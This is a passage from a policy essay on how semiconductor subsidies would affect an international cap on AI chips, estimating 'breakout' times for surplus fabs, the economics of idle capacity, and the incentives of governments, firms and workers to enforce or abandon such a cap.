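Erich Grunewald, who has studied Chinese chipmaking, questioned the lead times. He said construction takes two to three years in Taiwan and four in Arizona, so a policy adopted now could still change how much computing power each country has five or six years later. Manheim answered that TSMC took five years from its announcement to its first chips in Arizona, and that Nvidia plans its designs several generations ahead.

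Grunewald estimated that new limits on selling chips to China could affect Chinese AI models within about two years, and limits on selling chipmaking equipment within about five. Manheim came to accept that export controls probably matter, but not that chip production policy does. That position seems reasonable, because a government can block a shipment of finished chips within months, while a subsidy has no effect on computing power until someone has built and equipped a fab.

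Forecasts have since shifted in favour of Manheim's first case. Grunewald cited Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median date for AI that programs better than any human was then 2029. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. No fab begun now could open in time to contribute. TSMC's second Arizona fab might contribute a little, but TSMC announced it four years ago.

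Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. If that date is right, fabs that companies have not yet planned could supply many of the chips that matter.

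Manheim was writing about a race between countries, and a cap would change the calculation. The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A cap that worked would slow it down, and the longer it delayed powerful AI, the more of today's subsidised fabs would open before it arrived. A fab subsidised in 2026 may open too late to affect what AI can do in 2028 but still supply chips to a government that abandons a cap in 2031.

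### The present shortage

The industry currently has too little capacity for AI chips. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. According to CNAS, TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were only about 70% full in early 2025. Since late that year they have run near or above their rated capacity, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance. Customers have booked the 2-nanometre lines through 2028, and they had booked all of TSMC's fourth Arizona fab before construction began. By May 2026 renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, although computing power normally gets cheaper as newer chips appear.

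Memory is at least as scarce. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and the head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030. The shortage has also hurt consumers. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) cites a forecast by the market researcher IDC that shipments of phones and personal computers will both fall by about 14% this year.

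The shortage grew out of an earlier surplus. During the pandemic, customers who feared running short ordered the same chips twice, and manufacturers expanded to meet demand that did not exist. Repeated cycles like this have reduced the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. CNAS found that TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and in 2024 than in 2022, even as AI companies began buying far more chips. Those were the first two years of the American tax credit. Investment might have fallen further without the credit, but it clearly did not outweigh manufacturers' fear of empty fabs.

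Subsidies probably add the least capacity during a shortage like this one. Companies already want to build as fast as they can, and the limit is the time it takes to finish a cleanroom. A subsidy matters more to a company that doubts it will fill its fab. Wei, who has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real, expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. If it does, the fabs that would not have been built without subsidies may open when the market is weaker.

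There is no overbuild today, because overbuild means capacity beyond what a cap allows and no cap exists. A strict cap could create a lot of it at once. AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output this year. If a cap cut that to zero, other customers would have to buy almost two and a half times as many wafers as they do now to keep the lines full. A cap would also free up memory and make it cheaper, which phone makers would welcome, but they are unlikely to need that many processors.

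## How much surplus fabs could produce, and how fast, if a cap ended

If a cap on AI chips ended, the owners of surplus fabs could resume production, but the first new chips would probably take most of a year to arrive. In the meantime, a government that wanted to build a prohibited AI system could use the chips it already had. How much the surplus fabs matter depends largely on how many of those older chips still worked and who controlled them.

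### Breakout time

Arms-control specialists use "breakout time" for the time a country would need to produce enough material for a nuclear weapon after abandoning its commitments. The term became widely known through the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Negotiators wanted Iran to remain at least a year away from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, to give inspectors time to notice a violation and other governments time to respond. The deal limited both Iran's stock of enriched uranium and the centrifuges that could enrich more. Under a cap on AI chips, existing chips would roughly correspond to the uranium, and fabs to the centrifuges.

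The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran store many of its surplus centrifuges under inspection instead of destroying them, much as a cap might leave surplus fabs standing. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began expanding its enrichment again the next year.

A proposal from September 2026 would design a pause in AI development around breakout time, which is how long a skilled and well-funded violator would need to reach dangerous capabilities. These include AI improving itself without human help and helping someone carry out a biological attack. Governments would set the permitted level of AI to keep breakout time at two to three years, rather than ban AI above a fixed level. Estimates of breakout time are very uncertain, so a target of three years would leave some margin if the true figure were only one. Governments could allow more capable models if they allowed fewer chips. If someone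 leaked a much better algorithm, governments could lower the permitted level and have developers delete their strongest models.

This design could account for subsidised fabs better than a fixed limit could. If a new fab shortened a member's breakout time, the coalition could compensate by permitting fewer chips or only weaker models. But the other members would then face tighter limits because of one government's subsidy.

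The comparison with uranium has limits. AI chips run models that help researchers develop better AI, so progress could speed up during a breakout, whereas enriched uranium does not help a country design better centrifuges. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, while physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs. Developers also already have very capable models and a large stock of chips, but Iran had no bomb when it signed the nuclear deal.

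For a fab, breakout time can be written as a sum:

*B* = *r* + *w* + *p* + *i* + *t*.

Here *r* is the time to get the fab ready for AI chips, *w* the time to process the wafers, *p* the time to package and test the chips, *i* the time to install them in a data centre, and *t* the time to train the model, which depends on how many chips the fab has supplied.

### What one fab could make in a month

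The following calculation is an illustration with round numbers, not a published estimate. Suppose a leading-edge fab starts 20,000 wafers a month, each with room for 63 dies the size of an H100's, and 70% of the dies work. A month's wafers then provide

20,000 × 63 × 0.70 ≈ 880,000

In a month, the surplus fabs could produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents, if the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging keeps up. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a training run achieved 40% of that speed, the month's chips would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 33 days. A training run on them would pass the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, 10²⁴ FLOP, in less than an hour.

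A fab of this size is fairly small by TSMC's standards. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, cites forecasts that TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity will reach 140,000–200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. AI chips take just under 60% of that capacity, so a cap that barred them could leave a surplus on this one process of four to six times the example fab's capacity.

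The number of dies follows from geometry. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *A*, a common approximation is

dies per wafer ≈ π*d*²/(4*A*) − π*d*/√(2*A*),

where the second term allows for incomplete dies at the edge. A 300-millimetre wafer and the H100's 814 square millimetres give 63.

The yield of 70% is less certain, because foundries keep their yields secret. If defects fall at random with density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* without any defects is about e^(−*AD*). For 70% of dies as large as the H100's to be free of defects, the density must be about 0.044 defects per square centimetre. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, only 44% would be. But Nvidia sells H100s with some of their processing units switched off, so a die with a small defect is often still usable, and a 70% yield is plausible for a mature process.

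The training time also depends on the numerical precision used. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, and IFP puts its peak 8-bit speed at about 1,979 trillion operations a second. That is twice the 16-bit speed, so an 8-bit run would take half as long. But keeping 880,000 chips working together is difficult, and a developer might achieve less than 40% of peak speed, which would lengthen the run.

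Newer chip designs would yield somewhat more computing power from the same wafers. Nvidia's B200 combines two large dies and performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H200. The wafers would supply about 440,000 B200s, equivalent to 1.0 million H100s.

| Change to the example | H100-equivalents a month | Days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 880,000 | 33 |
| 44% yield | 560,000 | 52 |
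| 8-bit arithmetic | 880,000 | 17 |
| 30% of peak speed | 880,000 | 44 |
| B200s instead of H100s | 1.0 million | 29 |
| 100,000 wafers a month | 4.4 million | 7 |

The example may be slightly optimistic. Chiam and colleagues estimate that about 22,000 phone wafers could supply 300,000 of Google's TPU v7 chips. At that rate, 20,000 wafers would yield about 630,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 880,000 in the example, and the training run would take about two weeks longer.

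The fab would also continue to produce after the first month. If it supplies *n* chips a month, each performing *c* operations a month, and a developer uses every chip as soon as it arrives, the total after *m* months is

*F* = ½*ncm*².

In the example, *F* would reach 10²⁷ FLOP about 45 days after the first chips were installed, and 10²⁸ FLOP in under five months. Ten times as much training takes about three times as long because the number of chips keeps growing. In practice, developers would be somewhat slower because adding chips in the middle of a training run is awkward.

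### Compared with the chips that already exist

The 880,000 H100-equivalents would still be a small addition to the world's stock, which Epoch AI put at about 20 million at the end of 2025. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity has grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 52 million at the end of 2026. Emberson reports faster growth since 2022, about 3.3-fold a year, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That rate would bring the stock to 66 million.

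Sales figures point to the lower number. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, about 33 million H100-equivalents would be added in 2026, up from 13 million in 2025, and the stock would reach about 53 million.

The example fab's output in one month is less than 2% of the stock of 52 million, and the fab would need almost five years to match the whole stock. But it could match the holdings of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in under five months. Together they probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The fab would make about 2.6 million H100-equivalents in a quarter, while Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents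 of them in the third quarter of 2026, by the estimate in You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

### How fast Nvidia has restarted production

Nobody has capped AI chip output and then lifted the cap, but export controls have made Nvidia stop and restart production of particular chips. In April 2025 the United States banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for that market. Nvidia cancelled its H20 manufacturing capacity, and TSMC used the lines for other customers' chips, according to a report in The Information relayed by Dunya News. In July, after Washington assured Nvidia that it would allow sales again, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that restarting the supply chain would take nine months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*.

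Huang's figure of nine months is a useful estimate of *r* + *w* + *p* for a chip whose production lines have moved to other work. About 16 weeks of that come after the fab has made the processor die, which leaves about 23 weeks for reserving capacity and processing wafers. A government could order TSMC to put AI chips first, which would shorten the wait for capacity but do much less to speed up wafer processing.

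The restart of H200 production looked faster. After President Trump allowed exports to China in December 2025, Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock and asked TSMC to make more. A source cited in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) said TSMC was due to start work in the second quarter of 2026, but IFP estimates that Nvidia had already made about 250,000 new H200s by early March.

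TSMC probably did not start all these chips from blank wafers after the request, because there was hardly time to process the wafers and package the chips. Nvidia probably finished dies that it already had, or used lines that were still making H200s. A country could prepare for the end of a cap in the same way, by storing dies that needed only memory and packaging, which would remove *r* and *w* from its breakout time.

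Nvidia then changed its plans twice in a month. While waiting for Beijing to approve imports, it halted H200 production for China and moved the capacity to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Standard's *Nvidia halts China-bound H200 output, shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*. On 17 March, Huang said Nvidia was "restarting our manufacturing" of the H200, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026).

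These reversals show how quickly a company can change its orders. Changing what a fab is already making is harder. TSMC makes the H200 on a 4-nanometre process and Rubin on a 3-nanometre one, so it cannot turn a half-finished H200 wafer into Rubins. But large customers often reserve capacity two to three years ahead and decide much later which chips to make with it. If they kept their reservations under a cap and used them for phone chips or other permitted products, they could order AI chips soon after the cap ended.

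The delivery dates are weak evidence of how fast the factories can produce chips. When Nvidia announced that it was restarting H200 production for China, it had not yet delivered any of the newly permitted chips there, according to Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries came in August, under case-by-case Chinese import licences. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the $27,000 each that Reuters had reported, that would be about 89,000 chips.

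About 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That is about two-thirds of a month's output from the example fab, already packaged. Their owner would only have to install them and train a model, so *r*, *w* and *p* would all be zero. A cap on output would not affect such a stockpile. Chipmakers that expected a cap might even stockpile chips beforehand.

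### Four starting points

How soon a surplus fab could supply chips for a training run depends mainly on its condition when the cap ends. The fab could be making phone processors, idle with its machines installed, or an empty shell with no machines. For comparison, the table also includes a country that has no fab and must build one.

The second column gives the time until the fab can start 20,000 AI wafers a month. The third adds nine months for production, up to three for installation, one to collect a full month's output, and one for the training run. The times for the idle fab and the shell are rough judgements, because there is little public evidence about restarting or completing a leading-edge fab after years of disuse.

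| Starting point | Until the fab is ready for 20,000 AI wafers a month | Until a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Fab making phone chips | Little or no time | About 14 months |
| Equipped fab kept idle | A few months to 2 years | About 1½–3 years |
| Empty shell | 2–4 years | About 3–5 years |
| No fab | 3–6 years | About 4–7 years |

The phone fab is ready first because its machines are running and its workers are practised. It may have made AI chips before the cap. IFP notes that TSMC's Fab 21 in Arizona, which the CHIPS Act subsidises, produces both Apple chips and Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips on closely related 4-nanometre processes. The processes use the same main tools but differ in settings such as temperature and pressure. If a cap made the fab switch entirely to Apple chips, the recipes and masks for Blackwell would still exist unless the agreement required their destruction.

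Switching a fab between process generations would take longer. TSMC says its 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre families share 85–90% of their tools. A fab would have to replace or add the rest before it could make a chip designed for the other process. It could avoid this by making an older AI chip that suited its existing tools, which a government in a hurry might well prefer.

To restart an idle fab, its owner would have to test and adjust the machines, find workers and bring the yield back up. The upper estimate of two years is the longest that the new ESMC fab in Dresden should need to reach full output. An idle fab might take less time because it has made chips before, or more if its owner had neglected it. Most owners would want to avoid idling a fab because it is expensive.

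A shell would save construction time but still need the most expensive equipment. The table assumes that installing the machines takes half of the two to four years usually needed to build a fab. ASML makes only a few dozen extreme ultraviolet machines a year, so if several governments tried to equip their shells at once, some would have to wait much longer. The estimate for a country with no fab is close to the roughly five years that TSMC's first Arizona fab took.

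The totals could be too high because the steps overlap. A fab makes some chips before it reaches full output, and a developer can begin with those. The totals could also be too low because the table assumes that HBM, packaging and electricity are available.

The example fab's chips would need about a gigawatt of power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's computing fleet at 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The chips could be installed in three months only if a data centre already had the power and cooling for them. A long cap might make this easier, since chips that failed during it could not be replaced and would leave space free.

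Making phone chips, the cheapest way to use a surplus fab under a cap, therefore gives the shortest breakout time, 14 months. It keeps the owner in business and the subsidy useful, but it also keeps the fab ready to make AI chips. Fourteen months would meet the one-year standard of the Iran deal but not the two to three years in the September 2026 proposal. To meet the longer target, governments would have to leave some fabs idle or unequipped, or limit something else that AI chips need.

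### What could slow a restart

The example fab would need about 5.3 million stacks of HBM for a month's production of H200s, which have six stacks each. By comparison, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024. If memory were scarcer than processor dies, B200s would be a better choice. They have eight stacks each, but the same wafers would supply only half as many B200s, so the fab would need 3.5 million stacks for slightly more total computing power.

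Memory makers that switched to ordinary DRAM under a cap could keep making dies suitable for HBM, but HBM also requires machines that drill vertical connections through the dies and others that bond them into stacks. According to IFP, Hanmi has a near-monopoly on the bonding machines that SK Hynix uses. If SK Hynix sold or scrapped its bonding machines during a long cap, and Hanmi stopped making them, HBM production could take much longer to restart than processor production. HBM suppliers already agree volumes and prices with customers roughly 6 to 12 months in advance.

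Packaging would be a separate bottleneck. Each chip takes up more room on a packaging wafer than a processor die alone would, because the memory stacks have to fit beside the processor. If 30 chips fitted on a packaging wafer, the example fab would need about 29,000 of these wafers a month, roughly 40% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025. TSMC's packaging lines are also not all interchangeable. The H200 sits on a single piece of silicon wiring, while Blackwell uses small silicon bridges set in another material. The two methods share some equipment, and TSMC began moving capacity from the H200's method to Blackwell's in early 2025. Analysts expected Blackwell's method to rise from 35% of the total in the first quarter to 45% in the second, so this kind of conversion can be fairly quick if the plant is already running.

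Spare parts matter less if the whole agreement collapses than if one country leaves it. After a collapse, ASML and the other equipment makers could supply anyone who paid. But if only one country withdrew, MIRI's draft would forbid the remaining members to sell it chipmaking equipment. If the ban also covered parts and maintenance, the country's machines would become less reliable, although those in a fab that had been making phone chips would be working at the start. A government could stockpile parts beforehand, but inspectors might notice.

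Lost skills would show up first in the yield of large chips. Suppose a fab has 0.2 defects per square centimetre after a long interruption. About 82% of one-square-centimetre phone processors would be free of defects, but only 20% of dies as large as the H100's would be. If the fab could sell none of the defective dies, output in the example would fall to about 250,000 chips a month and the training run would take nearly four months. A fab that had made only phone processors for years might face a milder version of this problem, because small chips are less demanding.

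These bottlenecks affect how subsidies change a single country's breakout time. If the United States alone left an agreement, it could have leading-edge fabs in Arizona and still depend on South Korea for most of its HBM and Taiwan for most of its packaging. SK Hynix's memory plant in Indiana and Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona receive much smaller CHIPS Act awards than TSMC. Once the logic fabs exist, however, those two plants might do more to shorten an American breakout than another logic fab would.

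### When surplus fabs would matter

Surplus fabs would matter little if a cap ended soon after it began. Suppose the stock is 52 million H100-equivalents and a government or company can use 5% of it for a prohibited training run. Those 2.6 million H100-equivalents, about three months of the example fab's output, could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 11 days. The run would finish before a fab that had just switched from phone chips shipped its first AI chip. A country's breakout time is the time its fastest option takes, and for the next few years that option would be using its existing chips.

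Monitoring existing chips would make a secret training run much harder, so a violator who wanted to stay hidden might look for an unmonitored source of new chips. But a government that withdrew openly could expel the inspectors and use every chip on its territory the same day. Surplus fabs would become important to such a government only if most of the existing chips had worn out or had been removed or disabled under the agreement.

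How quickly chips would wear out under a cap is uncertain. The few years given in *If Anyone Builds It* may be too short, because companies often retire chips when better ones are available, and under a cap they would have reason to keep them. IFP reports that older chips are already in demand: Nvidia executives said in February 2026 that even the company's six-year-old Ampere products were sold out in the cloud, and Google has said that its eight-year-old chips are fully used.

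If 20% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, a stock of 52 million would fall to 17 million after five years and 6 million after ten. After ten years, the example fab could double the remaining stock in about six months. If only 10% failed each year, 18 million would remain after ten years, and the fab would need almost two years to double that stock. Surplus fabs would therefore matter much more at the end of a ten-year cap than at the end of a two-year one, even if nobody built more.

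Progress in algorithms could reverse this. If the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI assumes continued for five years under a cap, a result that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²⁴. About 3,600 H100s could do that much computation in 33 days, and the example fab would need only about 80 wafers to make them. But a violator would hardly need a fab, because it could easily find 3,600 chips in almost any remaining stock, and MIRI doubts that intelligence services could reliably locate clusters of fewer than 10,000 chips. A long cap therefore makes surplus fabs more important only if limits on AI research also hold.

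The effect also differs between countries because AI chips are very unevenly distributed. The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If these shares applied to a stock of 52 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have about 37 million and China about 5 million. The example fab would take three and a half years to double the American stock and six months to double the Chinese one. China could not equip such a fab today, because export controls keep it from buying extreme ultraviolet machines. A country that can buy these machines but owns few AI chips, such as Japan, could shorten its breakout time considerably by subsidising a single leading-edge fab.

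## How subsidised fabs affect the will and the means to enforce a cap

A surplus fab could help end a cap, because its owner loses money while the cap keeps it idle. Subsidies may weaken the will to enforce a cap by increasing the number of people who would gain if governments raised it. They may also weaken the means to enforce it by spreading chipmaking across more countries.

### Why an idle fab is expensive

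Most of a fab's costs continue even if it produces nothing. Accountants spread the price of the building and machines over their expected life and charge part of it each quarter as depreciation. Wages, maintenance and power for the cleanroom also change little with output. The costs that rise with output are mainly materials, such as blank wafers, chemicals and gases.

Let *F* be the fixed costs per month, *K* the fab's capacity in wafers per month, *u* its utilisation (the share of capacity in use) and *v* the variable cost of one wafer. Each wafer then costs

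*c*(*u*) = *F*/(*uK*) + *v*.

If fixed costs are a share *f* of a fab's total costs at 90% utilisation, a fall to 50% multiplies the cost per wafer by 1 + 0.8*f*.

In the third quarter of 2026, the Chinese foundry SMIC ran at 97.3% of capacity and sold 3.03 million wafers, counted in a size with less than half the area of the wafers used in leading-edge fabs. Revenue was $3.19 billion and the cost of sales was $2.24 billion, including $946 million (42%) of depreciation and amortisation, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). On average, each wafer therefore brought in about $1,052 and cost $737, including $312 of depreciation and amortisation.

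The table keeps revenue per wafer at that level and varies how much of the cost is fixed. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of sales.

| Fixed share of SMIC's third-quarter costs | Cost per wafer at 90% utilisation | Cost per wafer at 50% | Increase | Gross margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (depreciation only) | $763 | $1,032 | 35% | 2% |
| 70% | $779 | $1,226 | 57% | −17% |
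| 100% | $797 | $1,435 | 80% | −36% |

The true share of costs that don't rise with output is probably well above 42%. SMIC sold 5.7% more wafers than in the previous quarter, but its cost of sales fell by 0.4%, which would be very odd if more than half of its costs rose with output. A change in product mix may explain some of this. SMIC also works mostly on older processes, and a fab full of extreme ultraviolet machines would probably have more depreciation.

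A foundry's profits depend on more than utilisation. SMIC's gross margin rose from 25.3% to 29.9% as utilisation rose from 93.7% to 97.3%. On the assumptions in the table, higher utilisation accounts for only one to three percentage points of that rise. 文 (2026), in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*, reported that the company also credits a better mix of products.

TSMC could bear idle capacity much more easily. Its gross margin was 62.3% in the last quarter of 2025. If its lines had been 90% full and all its costs fixed, a fall to 50% would have cut gross profit by about 71% and left a margin of about 32%. TSMC would survive this, but a new foundry such as Rapidus has no comparable profits to draw on.

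### Who would want the cap raised

Building a fab increases what its owner gains from a higher cap. On SMIC's figures, a company that has not yet built can expect $314 from each wafer after all costs. Once the fab exists, the owner bears the depreciation whether or not it makes more wafers, so an extra wafer is worth at least $626. A grant reduces the owner's loss from idle lines but not this gain, so a subsidised owner has as much reason as any other to ask for a higher cap. Without the subsidy, the fab might not have been built, or at least not in that country.

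A strict cap would put much of TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing at risk. TSMC's total revenue for January to August 2026 was NT$3.39 trillion, 39.3% more than a year earlier, according to TSMC (2026). If high-performance computing made up 68% of this, as it did in the third quarter, it brought in about NT$2.3 trillion in eight months. The amount at risk is smaller, because not all of that revenue comes from AI chips and TSMC could sell some of the wafers to other customers.

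Workers and their unions would often side with fab owners against a cap. When TSMC planned to bring workers from Taiwan to install equipment in Arizona, the state's building trades council objected. TSMC settled the dispute in December 2023 with an agreement that reportedly included support for a training programme, according to the Congressional Research Service. A council that could win such an agreement from the world's largest foundry would probably resist a cap that stopped construction of the next fab. Workers who operate existing fabs have less to fear from a cap if their production lines can switch to phone chips.

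Chip subsidies are designed to give regions an interest in the industry. In his executive order implementing the CHIPS Act, President Biden told officials to expand "regional manufacturing and innovation ecosystems". Both senators behind the bill to extend the tax credit come from states with large subsidised fabs. However, local people may oppose a project before it is built. In the Philippines, more than 70 organisations have formed a network against a planned manufacturing and data hub that they fear will strain water and electricity supplies and displace Indigenous people (Maxwell 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*). A region's support for a plant probably grows once people there depend on it for work.

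Lenders would have a weaker interest than shareholders in raising the cap, because they need the borrower to earn enough to repay them but do not share in profits beyond that. TSMC, the borrower of most of the $5.5 billion in CHIPS Act loans, could repay from its other business. Lenders to a new foundry such as Rapidus would be in a much worse position.

A government that owns shares in a chipmaker has to regulate a company whose losses it partly bears. The United States is Intel's largest shareholder, with 9.9%. If a cap took $10 billion off Intel's value, the government would lose about $1 billion, which is too little to decide its policy on AI. Its political commitment to Intel probably matters more. The Congressional Research Service cites some analysts who expect Intel to become a "national champion" and others who warn of favouritism. If a cap gave the United States an allowance of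 AI chips to divide among its fabs, the government might be tempted to give Intel more than its share.

A cap could hurt Intel even if it made no AI chips. TSMC would have spare leading-edge capacity to offer the customers Intel needs for its Ohio fab, and would probably cut prices to fill it.

In China, ownership is spread more widely among public bodies. Minority shareholders in SMIC's subsidiaries were entitled to $223 million of its $651 million profit in the third quarter, about 34%. SMIC's local partners include investment companies owned by the city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen. These governments therefore have a direct financial reason to keep the fabs running at full capacity, and China's national leaders would have to overrule them to enforce a strict cap.

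### Whether public money makes companies easier to bind

Subsidies could also make a cap easier to enforce, because a company that depends on the state has reason to accept its conditions. Chipmakers have already accepted limits on their expansion in China under the CHIPS Act's guardrails, and ESMC has agreed to prioritise certain orders in a crisis. The government also learns more about a company's plans and finances when it reviews its grant application.

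The American experience gives this argument some support. After the awards were final, Trump still persuaded TSMC and Micron to promise more investment. But he used this influence to get more capacity, which a booming market already encouraged. The Congressional Research Service had identified no award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced by July 2026, so it is unclear whether officials would withdraw money from a company that refused.

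The government's influence over a company also weakens once the company has received its grant or tax credit and finished its fab, because it then has less to lose. The government gave up part of its influence over Intel when it released the company from its project milestones. By the time a cap took effect, most of today's recipients might owe the government little, and the government would have to rely on ordinary law, which binds unsubsidised companies too.

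A government can also become dependent on the fab owner it subsidises. After spending billions on a fab, it would be embarrassed if a cap caused the owner to fail. The owner could ask for more money or a higher allowance, and the finance ministry might see the higher allowance as cheaper.

### Whether higher prices would compensate producers

A cap would make AI chips scarcer and raise their price. If a cap halved output and the price doubled, revenue would stay the same while spending on materials fell. More generally, a cap that removed a share *q* of output would leave revenue unchanged if the price rose to 1/(1 − *q*) times its former level. Demand in late 2025 was about three times what TSMC could produce, so a large price rise is plausible. The industry as a whole might therefore tolerate a moderate cap, or even profit from it, but a cap of zero would eliminate its revenue from AI chips.

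The fab's owner might not receive the extra money from a cap, though. During a shortage of wafers, a foundry can charge more because its customers can't buy them elsewhere. Under a cap, wafers would be plentiful, but permits to make AI chips would be scarce. If governments gave the permits to designers such as Nvidia, foundries would have to compete for their orders, and most of the gain would go to the designers. If the foundries held the permits, they could charge more.

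SMIC's recent prices are consistent with this. In *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, a note for the broker Everbright, 付 and 王 (2026) report that price increases SMIC negotiated with its customers are taking effect in stages. SMIC's management expects wafers to remain scarce in 2027 and prices to hold or rise for chips that support AI systems, automotive and industrial chips, and other specialised chips. It sees no basis for price increases on chips for phones and cheaper consumer products, where demand is weak. Under a cap, many leading-edge fabs would turn to these chips, and their extra wafers would push prices down further.

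Even producers who profited from a cap would each want an exception. If AI chips sold for far more than the cost of making one more, any producer with idle production lines would gain by exceeding its allowance while the others kept to theirs. Owners of existing AI chips would have a steadier interest in the cap because it would protect the value of their chips. The five large technology companies that own most of these chips might therefore support a freeze on output that chipmakers opposed, unless they expected to need many more chips themselves.

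### More sites and more governments

Plans to cap or monitor AI chips depend on production being concentrated in a small number of factories. Scher and colleagues say that tracking new chips relies on this concentration in the supply chain. Biden's executive order described it as a weakness and told officials to reduce reliance on "overly concentrated foreign production". To this extent, American subsidies are meant to reduce the concentration that a cap would need.

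This conflict exists even if subsidies don't increase world capacity. The evidence that they move fabs is much stronger than the evidence that they add them, and moving fabs is enough to disperse production. If TSMC keeps to its plan for its second Kumamoto fab, it will make 3-nanometre chips in Japan as well as Taiwan. Rapidus would add another company, and Chips Act 2.0 would add a European site if it gets funding.

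The extra sites would not be very hard to inspect. A leading-edge fab is a huge building with a known address, and a coalition that could watch ten of them could probably watch twenty. Keeping every host government willing to enforce the cap would be harder. Suppose each host has a 95% chance of enforcing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is about 90% with two hosts and about 74% with six. In reality the decisions would not be independent, since one country's withdrawal might lead others to leave or make them work harder to hold the agreement together.

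A country's withdrawal from a cap would matter most if it could make complete AI chips by itself. Japan could have a leading-edge logic fab and still lack advanced packaging. The United States is subsidising logic, HBM and packaging together, so even as production spreads to more countries, one country is getting closer to making the whole chip. This could weaken a cap more than another logic fab elsewhere would, because other members could no longer stop the United States from exceeding the cap by withholding parts.

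Scher and colleagues warn that "the loosening of supply chain bottlenecks" becomes more likely the longer an agreement is delayed. They also expect AI hardware to spread, making it harder to find and monitor. Krueger similarly warns that as chipmaking technology advances and spreads, any effort to dismantle the supply chain is bound to miss something. Governments might then be tempted to spy on people to find the remaining chips, or to use hidden chips themselves.

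These warnings are persuasive about chips, whose stock tripled in 2025, but somewhat less so about the ability to make them. Krueger argues that Chinese industrial espionage has not managed to copy TSMC's knowledge because the team holds it collectively and no single employee has it. TSMC's wish to bring its own workers to Arizona also suggests that the skills are hard to transfer. A TSMC fab in another country gives that country's government a building and a trained workforce, but not necessarily the ability to develop the next process.

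The supply of extreme ultraviolet machines would also remain concentrated, because every new leading-edge fab outside China buys them from ASML, however many countries subsidise fabs. But controlling ASML's sales would affect only future deliveries. Machines already installed with the help of subsidies can run for years, and governments would have to find them and supervise them on site.

### Fabs under American law

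Subsidies that bring fabs to the United States make a cap easier to enforce at those fabs. Congress could forbid TSMC's Arizona fabs from making AI chips, or require them to admit inspectors, and American courts could punish violations. Washington would need the consent of Taiwan's government to do the same there, or would have to pressure TSMC through its customers and suppliers.

Moving a fab from Taiwan to Arizona also adds no new party to an agreement, because no serious cap could work without the United States. It may even make negotiations easier by reducing production in a place whose status China disputes. The dispersal argument is therefore strongest against subsidies in countries that do not yet make advanced chips, and weaker against those that move production to a country already essential to the cap.

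American law would help enforce a cap only if American leaders wanted one. If they changed their minds, the government withdrawing from the agreement would also control the fabs in Arizona. China might therefore distrust the agreement because of the large American supply chain, and ask for limits on those fabs before accepting limits on its own.

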